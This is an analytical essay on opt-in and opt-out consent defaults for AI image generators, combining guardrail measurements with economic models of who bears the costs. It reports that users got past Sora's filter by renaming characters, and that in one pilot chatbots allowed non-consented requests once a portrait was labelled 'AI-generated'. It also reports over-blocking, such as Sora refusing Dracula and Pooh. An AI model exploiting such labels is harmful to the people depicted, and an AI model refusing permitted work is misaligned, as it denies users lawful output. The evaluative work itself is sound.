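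To choose a detector, the team tested 14 image-reading models on 14,809 pictures that people had labelled. The best one was right 67.7% of the time, compared with 54% for always answering "no". Its F1 score, which combines how many real cases a test finds with how often its positive results are correct, was 0.71 out of 1.

Together, those scores imply that the detector spotted about 86% of the pictures that showed their subject and wrongly flagged nearly half of those that didn't. In some of the latter, it may have correctly found a different subject, because people had labelled each picture for one particular subject while the detector looked for any. The detector could also miss characters it had never seen. The percentages of recognisable pictures are therefore rough, but the comparison between models is more reliable because the same detector checked every model's pictures.

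The refusal rates don't depend on the detector. The team counted a refusal when a company's system returned an error code for blocked content, but the code doesn't give a reason for the block. Google's Nano Banana had no such code, so the team counted its "unknown" errors instead.

A company that checked its outputs with this detector would wrongly refuse a great many pictures. Companies probably have better tools, since they can train a checker on their own rules and on pictures that owners supply, but they haven't published how accurately those tools detect characters.

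### Refusing characters that nobody owns

A guardrail over-blocks when it refuses a request that the rule allows. Sora did this after OpenAI dropped the opt-out default for characters in October 2025. 404 Media found that Sora refused the Steamboat Willie version of Mickey Mouse, Winnie the Pooh, and a video of Dracula in Paris. Bram Stoker published *Dracula* in 1897, and the first Pooh book entered the US public domain in 2022.

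Sora's message about "similarity to third-party content" hints at the cause. A filter that looks for similarity will have trouble separating the public-domain 1928 Mickey Mouse from the later versions that Disney still owns, because they look so alike. A person can tell them apart by details such as the white gloves Mickey acquired later, but a company that fears a lawsuit has little reason to build a filter that checks for such details.

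Nobody seems to have counted how often Sora made this mistake, and users' complaints are a poor substitute because they may object to the rule itself. For example, Gizmodo's *You Can't Use Copyrighted Characters in OpenAI's Sora Anymore* quoted a user who said copyrighted material was "the only reason this app was so fun". Creative Bloq's *Did OpenAI really not see the Sora 2 copyright controversy coming* reported that some users got constant warnings while others evaded the filter by changing characters' names or using unofficial images, so the filter was probably both too strict and too loose.

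Before Sora's launch, OpenAI measured how often its filters wrongly blocked harmless videos. The rate ranged from 0.9% in the extremism category to 5.4% in the self-harm category. The only category that involved likeness was sexual content, at 2.4%. None covered characters, and OpenAI tightened its character rule after the tests.

### What stricter filters cost

In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured over-blocking in four image models from different companies. They used a language model to write 4,600 harmless requests that sound risky, covering nine categories. The copyright category included lawful uses of protected material, such as teaching. They also wrote harmful counterparts to a sample of the requests.

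DALL·E 3 gave the most useful comparison because the researchers tested it both through OpenAI's developer API and inside ChatGPT. Through the API, it refused 5.5% of harmless copyright requests and 34.5% of harmful ones. In ChatGPT, it refused 47% and 72%. The researchers suspected that ChatGPT used the same filters with stricter settings. If so, the stricter settings roughly doubled the refusal rate for harmful requests and raised the rate for harmless ones more than eightfold.

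Across companies and categories, systems that handled harmful requests more safely also refused more harmless ones, with a correlation of about 0.9. The exact rates don't apply to everyday use, because the team selected requests that another model tended to refuse, and the image models are now old. The team also treated educational uses as lawful, which a cautious company might dispute.

Rewriting a request instead of refusing it is only a partial solution, because the rewrite can change what the user asked for. When Cheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmless requests to avoid refusals, it kept the original meaning in 66% of those about sexual content and only 44% of those about illegal activities. They didn't test copyright requests, but a user who asks for Steamboat Willie could likewise get an unfamiliar cartoon mouse without being told that the request was changed.

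More recent measurements cover other subjects. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a September test of stereotypes in image models, found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, including some neutral ones about national groups. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no image for 0.3%. Over-blocking evidently still varies widely between companies. There seems to be no later count for public-domain characters, though anyone could easily make one by asking each generator for a few hundred characters whose copyright has expired.

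### Whether systems respect permission records

After recognising someone, a system must also apply that person's choice correctly. Ren tested this in November 2026 with a pilot of 1,014 runs on the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Kimi. The only person depicted was Ren, who had consented to the study.

Each chatbot received a picture of Ren and a request from a made-up marketing team, which wanted it for either a conference programme or a skincare advert. A written record stated whether the person in the picture had agreed. There were six versions:

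- permission for this use
- no record
- a refusal
- permission for a different use
- permission since withdrawn
- no record, but a claim that the person had agreed verbally

In most runs, the prompt also stated a rule that using a real person's likeness requires valid permission for that purpose. The chatbot had to allow the request, block it or ask for verification. In the main set of English runs, the five systems allowed all 60 requests with permission and none of the 300 without. They also allowed none in a wider set of 540 runs without valid permission, which included some in Chinese and some with an edited photo.

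The models responded differently when permission was missing or rested on a verbal claim. ChatGPT asked for verification in 23 of 24 such runs, while Kimi did so in 5 and mostly blocked the request. Neither response produces the image, but asking for verification shows the user how to get it. Under an opt-in default, that could help people who would give permission if asked. Asking for verification is also stricter than Sora's rule for family photos, which accepted the user's word that everyone in them had consented.

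Ren then removed the rule and asked each system to write instructions for an image generator, plus a caption. The systems complied in 12 of the 75 runs without valid permission. ChatGPT accounted for nine of those, each time with a warning about the permission. No system complied when the person had refused or withdrawn consent, but they complied in 4 of the 15 runs where there was no record at all. Without the rule, their behavior was therefore close to an opt-out default, and a company that wants opt-in has to say so in the instructions it gives the system.

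### When an "AI-generated" label removes the person

In another experiment, Ren added a note about where the picture came from. With the rule in place and no permission on record, the systems allowed none of 29 requests without the note and 5 of 30 with it. When the note also named the marketing team as the copyright holder of the image file, they allowed 8 of 30.

All 13 mistakes involved a realistic portrait of Ren that ChatGPT had made from a photo, with a note calling it AI-generated. In the systems' reasoning, an AI-generated picture doesn't show a real person, so nobody's permission was needed. They made no mistakes with the original photo, which had a note saying it came from a camera. If Ren had refused, they blocked every request under the rule, whatever the note said.

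This could let people get around an opt-in default. A stranger could use one generator to make a portrait of the dental nurse, then give it to another system that treats her as fictional because the image is labeled "AI-generated". These labels are becoming more common, partly because European law requires them. Companies can reduce the risk by stating that their rule covers any depiction of an identifiable person, including an AI-generated one, as Ren recommends.

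The pilot shows that this mistake happens but not how often. It used one person and one AI-generated portrait, with three runs for each combination of conditions. The systems returned decisions or written instructions, not pictures. Ren used Claude, one of the systems tested, to run the experiment, and has a commercial project on licensing artists' likenesses.

More importantly, every record referred to "the person shown in the attached image", so the systems never had to work out whose record to look up. A generator that checks the Human Consent Registry would have to do that first. In two runs Gemini mistook Ren's AI-generated portrait for an unrelated public figure, although it blocked both requests. The systems applied a clear rule to a clear record almost perfectly, which suggests that recognising people and characters is the harder task.

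### How the errors add up

A filter can miss a subject it should block or block a request it should allow. The default determines how many requests are exposed to each mistake.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests for cartoon characters, 400 involve protected characters and 600 involve invented or public-domain ones. The owners behind 100 of the 400 have objected, and those behind the other 300 have said nothing. The filter misses 10% of the characters it screens for. Under opt-in, it screens for all protected characters and wrongly blocks 4% of the requests it should allow. Under opt-out, it screens for a quarter as many characters, so it might wrongly block 1%.

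| | Opt-in | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Protected characters that slip past the filter | 40 | 10 |
| Protected characters that the rule allows because the owner is silent | 0 | 300 |
| Allowed requests that the filter wrongly blocks | 24 | 9 |

The opt-in system makes more mistakes of both kinds because it has more to enforce. But it produces 40 pictures without the owner's agreement, while the opt-out system produces 310. A company that reported only its filter's mistakes would make opt-out look better for owners than it is. The real error rates are unknown, and stricter settings would reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other, as they seem to have done in ChatGPT.

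An opt-in system can screen photos of real people without identifying strangers, because it can refuse every uploaded photo of a realistic person unless the face matches someone who has agreed. This blocks many photos of people who wouldn't have minded, but it rarely allows a depiction of someone who has never heard of the product.

An opt-out system has to compare each uploaded face with the faces of everyone who has opted out. If it wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons, and a million people have opted out, it will produce on average one false match for each photo of someone who hasn't. The company could require closer matches, but the system would then miss more of the people who did opt out. An opt-out for faces therefore gets harder to enforce as more people use it.

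### Models that anyone can download

Both defaults assume that a company sees each request and can refuse it. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model itself, so people can run it on their own computers. If the dental nurse opts out of ChatGPT, her choice doesn't affect a copy of an open-weight model on a stranger's laptop, and an opt-in rule doesn't either.

The three open-weight models that Hoag and colleagues ran themselves refused none of the 1,809 prompts. They produced a recognisable subject in 34% to 44% of cases, about the same as most of the commercial systems. Cheng and colleagues added a separate safety checker to another open-weight model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. With the checker, the model refused none of the harmful copyright requests and only 0.5% of the harmless ones, because the checker looks mostly for sexual content. Someone running a model at home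 can usually switch such a checker off.

A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can add filters, though it may not add many. The Stability AI models that Hoag and colleagues used through Amazon's cloud platform refused only about 1% of prompts. Developers can also leave certain characters or faces out of the training data. An owner's refusal could apply to every copy of a model only if it came before release, when the developer could still act on it. Even then, users can teach the model a missing face from a few photos, as the thousands of downloadable deepfake models show.

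Open-weight models weaken both defaults in the same way. They matter most for people targeted by a determined abuser, who has a reason to install the software. Someone who wants a quick picture of SpongeBob on a bicycle is more likely to use ChatGPT, where the default still determines what they get.

The open-weight models in these tests also came out in 2024, and there seems to be no similar test of newer ones. Newer models may draw named people and characters more accurately, but their developers could also have removed more of them from the training data.

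## Comparing the costs of the two defaults

Even with a perfect filter, each default produces the wrong result for some people. Under opt-out, a dental nurse who would hate to appear in a stranger's video can appear in one because she never found the opt-out form. Under opt-in, a fan can't have a drawing that the character's owner would happily have allowed. Economists and lawyers have compared mistakes like these since the 1960s, mostly in disputes over pollution, accidents and contracts.

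### If bargaining cost nothing

The economist Ronald Coase began this work with *The Problem of Social Cost* in 1960. Others drew a theorem from it. As Medema (2020) states it, rational people who can bargain at no cost will use resources efficiently, whoever holds the rights at the start.

Suppose a fan would pay up to $8 for a clip of SpongeBob, and Paramount would allow it for $5. If Paramount holds the right, the fan pays it between $5 and $8. If the fan holds the right, Paramount would have to offer him more than $8 to give up the clip, but stopping it is worth only $5 to Paramount. The fan gets the clip under both rules, and the rule only decides whether Paramount gets paid.

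Free bargaining doesn't always lead to the same outcome under both defaults, though, because people's wealth affects what they can offer. Calabresi and Melamed (1972) made this point in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* with two neighbours, one who likes noise and one who likes silence. The dental nurse might refuse $5,000 to let a stranger fake a video of her, but have only $200 to spend on stopping one, so she can afford to keep her face out of the video only if she starts with the right.

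Coase himself thought costless bargaining very unrealistic. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), which is about training, argues that the costs of finding owners, negotiating and enforcing would make it prohibitively expensive to connect millions of creators with dozens of AI companies for each use. In the SpongeBob example, the fan and Paramount have $3 to gain between them, and a single email from a lawyer costs more than that. So the right usually stays with whoever holds it at the start.

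### Vetoes and set prices

Calabresi and Melamed distinguished who holds a right from how the law protects it. Under what they called a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it at a price the holder accepts, so the holder has a veto. Under a liability rule, anyone can take it by paying a price that a court or government sets. An opt-in default gives Paramount a veto, while the compulsory licence for cover songs is a liability rule.

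Vetoes work badly when a project needs many people's agreement. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a town wants to build a park on land split among 1,000 owners. The park is worth $10 million to the residents, and each owner would accept as little as $8,000, or $8 million in all. But if enough owners hold out for more than $10,000, hoping for a larger share of the gain, the town can't build the park. A clip with a song can have the same problem, since the singers, the songwriter and the owner of a sample can each hold out.

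A set price keeps owners from blocking a deal by holding out, but it may underpay an owner who is attached to the land, or a cartoonist like Bill Watterson who doesn't want toys of his characters made at any price. Scholars still disagree about whether set prices or vetoes work better. *Optional Law in Property* describes later articles claiming that some set-price schemes beat vetoes even when bargaining is easy, and property scholars who answer that the articles' examples aren't property law.

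When bargaining is too expensive, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on whoever can best weigh it against the benefit, which for accidents and pollution tends to mean whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. This fairly clearly favors opt-in for Meta's tagging feature, because Meta could have asked every account holder with one notification, while each account holder would have had to read the news and then find the switches. The better default is less clear for Disney, which can write to OpenAI about as easily as OpenAI can write to Disney.

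### Making the better-informed side speak

In contract law, a "default rule" fills a gap when the parties haven't settled a point. The obvious choice is the term most people would have agreed to. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner proposed sometimes choosing a term that one side dislikes instead, so that this side has to speak up and reveal what it knows. They called this a penalty default.

A standard illustration is an English case from 1854, in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late and the mill stood idle. The court held that the carrier didn't owe the lost profits because nobody had told it they were at risk. A miller who stands to lose a lot therefore has a reason to tell the carrier, which can then charge more or take more care. Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, notes that scholars have since argued about which real rules, if any, fit the description.

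An AI company knows that its generator exists, what it can do and when it will launch, while the dental nurse knows none of this. Under opt-in, a company that wants to use her face has to tell her about the product, whereas under opt-out it has no reason to tell her anything and learns nothing from her silence. Opt-out did bring out information from Disney, which knew about Sora and objected within days.

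But a penalty only makes a company speak if the company has a reason to avoid it, and OpenAI would lose very little by leaving out an unknown web comic.

### A cost for each kind of subject

A small model makes the comparison concrete. It gives each kind of subject, such as private people or film studios, an average cost under each default:

- Opt-out cost = q[(1 − t)h + t·a]
- Opt-in cost = (1 − q)[(1 − r)v + r·b]

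A share q of subjects would object to being depicted. Under opt-out, a share t of them opt out, at a burden of a each in time and trouble, and the rest each suffer a harm of h. The other subjects, a share 1 − q, wouldn't mind. Under opt-in, a share r of these register, at a burden of b each, and for each one who doesn't, people lose pictures worth v.

The three cases below use invented numbers. Filling in a form counts as a harm of 1 under either default, so a harm of 10 is as bad as filling in ten forms.

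| Subject | q | t | h | r | v | Opt-out cost | Opt-in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private person | 0.8 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.05 | 1 | 7.64 | 0.20 |
| Owner nobody can find | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Vigilant studio | 0.6 | 0.95 | 5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

Among private people, 80% object to being depicted, but under opt-out only 5% of them file an opt-out. The other 95% of objectors each suffer a harm of 10, which averages 0.8 × 0.95 × 10 = 7.60 per private person. Filling in the forms adds 0.04, for a total of 7.64. Under opt-in, most of the 20% who wouldn't mind being depicted don't register, but the pictures lost are worth little, so the total is 0.20.

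Nearly all of the 7.64 opt-out cost comes from people who object but don't fill in the form. An objector who fills it in loses 1, however bad the video would have been, while one who doesn't loses 10. If private people acted as often as the studio does, the opt-out cost would fall from 7.64 to 1.16. For the studio, most of the opt-out cost is paperwork, and the two defaults have almost the same total cost.

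### How much depends on the invented numbers

For private people, opt-in costs less than opt-out as long as more than about 10% of them would object, with everything else in the table fixed. Halving the table's 80% figure twice, to 20%, would not change that result.

Modest changes in the assumptions reverse the studio result. If 65% of studios would object instead of 60%, opt-in costs less than opt-out, at 0.70 against 0.78. Opt-in also costs less if 70% of willing studios register instead of half, which a company might achieve by phoning them.

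The result for the untraceable owner would reverse only if the harm to the owner were about nine times larger. But a company can't easily tell the missing owner of the 1965 raccoon from a web-comic artist who hasn't heard of the product. Suppose 70% of such artists would object, 5% of those who object act, the harm is 5, and the other values match the private person's. Then opt-out costs 3.36 for them and opt-in costs 0.30. If they make up more than about a fifth of the silent owners, opt-in has the lower cost for the whole group, but it would also block depictions of the raccoon.

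The model also treats a and t as facts about people, although companies and lawmakers partly choose them. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) discusses Ayres's later idea of "sticky defaults", which the law makes hard to leave, for example by requiring a phone call or a registered letter. A company can also make a default hard to leave by requiring an ID check. Objecting can take more than time. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) reports that French publishers who wanted to stay out of Google's AI training had to block its crawler altogether.

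A third party can also act for the owner. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) attributes between 15% and 78% of opt-outs from AI training to defaults set by website platforms, and finds that most owners who are left to choose do nothing. A platform that opts everyone out raises t for owners who would object, but it also opts out owners who wouldn't. The paper considers it legally unsettled whether a platform's default counts as the owner's decision.

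### Adding the guardrail's mistakes

Suppose the filter is no longer perfect, but misses 10% of the subjects it should block and wrongly refuses 4% of permitted requests under opt-in and 1% under opt-out. These are the same invented rates as in the earlier example of 1,000 cartoon requests. An objector who opts out still suffers a tenth of the harm after filling out the form. Under opt-in, all objectors suffer a tenth of the harm without having done anything.

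| Subject | Opt-out, perfect filter | Opt-out, leaky filter | Opt-in, perfect filter | Opt-in, leaky filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private person | 7.64 | 7.68 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Owner nobody can find | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Vigilant studio | 0.72 | 1.02 | 0.80 | 1.06 |

The lower-cost default in each row is the same as before, but the cost of opt-in for private people is now almost five times as high, and nearly all of it comes from leaks. The cost of opt-in falls slightly for the untraceable owner, because the filter sometimes lets through a drawing that no one would have minded.

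As before, the studio is the case where the less costly default can change. Once the filter misses more than about 20% of subjects, opt-in costs less than opt-out, because some of the clips that get past the filter under opt-in show characters whose owners would have agreed. The real miss rates for characters are unknown. Hoag and colleagues found that all 14 models they tested readily drew recognisable subjects, but the companies may not have been trying to block every subject. The team also warns that using a language model to help write the prompts may have triggered extra refusals, so ordinary users may get past the filters more often.

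Wrongful refusals matter most where many owners have opted in. If the opt-in filter refused half of all permitted requests, the studio's opt-in cost would rise from 1.06 to 1.34, while the private person's would barely change because few private people opt in. The model also leaves out the cost of refusing characters that have no owner, such as Dracula.

### Who pays

The totals don't show who bears the costs. The whole 7.64 under opt-out falls on the private people in the pictures, while most of the 0.20 under opt-in falls on users who don't get a picture. The company that picks the default bears neither cost, which is a good reason not to expect it to pick the one with the lower total.

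In *Cost Benefit Analysis, copyright law and AI*, the economist Ruth Towse writes that the choice between opt-in and opt-out is about whether the owner or the user should bear the cost of licensing. Towse, who had a minor role in a cost-benefit study of AI training that the British government commissioned, questions whether the method is a valid way to decide copyright policy. She argues that the choice of what to count is not neutral, even if the procedure itself may be. This is a bigger concern for a model whose numbers are invented, so the points at which its answer changes are more informative than its totals.

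The government compared its options in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence: Impact Assessment* (2026) without putting money values on them. It listed the cost of setting up an opt-out, what owners lose if they never act, and the time they spend learning about the system, negotiating, monitoring and enforcing. It expected owners' compliance costs to be highest under a training exception with an opt-out, and negotiating costs to be highest if everything had to be licensed. Both kinds of cost would fall more heavily on small businesses, and 93% of British creative firms have fewer than ten staff. *Governing Copyright Responsibly* cites a British finding that small creators are the least likely to reserve their rights, and the US Copyright Office's prediction that licensing deals would overlook them or offer them poor terms.

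Comparing totals can't settle how the gains should be split. Ben-Shahar (2009), in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, points out that some gaps in contracts, such as a missing price, only affect who gets what, so no single term is the most efficient. He explores filling those gaps with the terms the stronger party would have obtained. For a generated clip, that would give Disney good terms and the web-comic artist bad ones. She may well have ended up with those terms by bargaining, but that is a weak argument for giving them to her.

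### Rights that are not for trading

The model weighs the nurse's humiliation against the user's amusement, so opt-out would win if enough users were amused. Many people would say that their amusement shouldn't count at all when the picture is a fake nude. Calabresi and Melamed had a third category for such cases, the inalienable right, which its holder can't sell even to a willing buyer. Their reasons for such rules included harm to third parties, harms that can't sensibly be given a price, and protecting people from their own moments of bad judgment. A ban on sexual images of children is a rule of this kind, and it applies under either default.

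The model also leaves out the value of pictures whose subjects object. A prime minister who hates the lifeboat picture counts only as a harmed objector, and the angrier he is, the stronger the case for opt-in looks, even though his anger doesn't weaken voters' claim to mock him. Anyone using the model for politicians would have to add the value of the satire, which would make the argument about free speech rather than the burden of filling in forms.

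### People who only watch

A clip can fool viewers whether or not its subject agreed to it. Calabresi and Melamed describe the same problem when a man sells his land to a polluter. The neighbours suffer, but there are too many of them to join together and pay him not to sell. According to the British assessment, altered footage can also reduce trust in news organisations that had nothing to do with it.

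Suppose the generator's pictures of a subject harm viewers by an amount e, which is the same for every kind of subject. With a perfect filter, opt-out allows pictures of the 43% of studios that did not opt out, while opt-in allows 20%. Opt-in becomes the better default for the studio once e exceeds about 0.35, roughly a third of the trouble of filling in a form. For the untraceable owner, e would have to exceed about 0.8, which seems unlikely because a cartoon raccoon would probably not fool anyone. Realistic video of private people could harm viewers far more, but opt-in was already much better there. A visible label would reduce e under both defaults and bring them back close to a tie for the studio.
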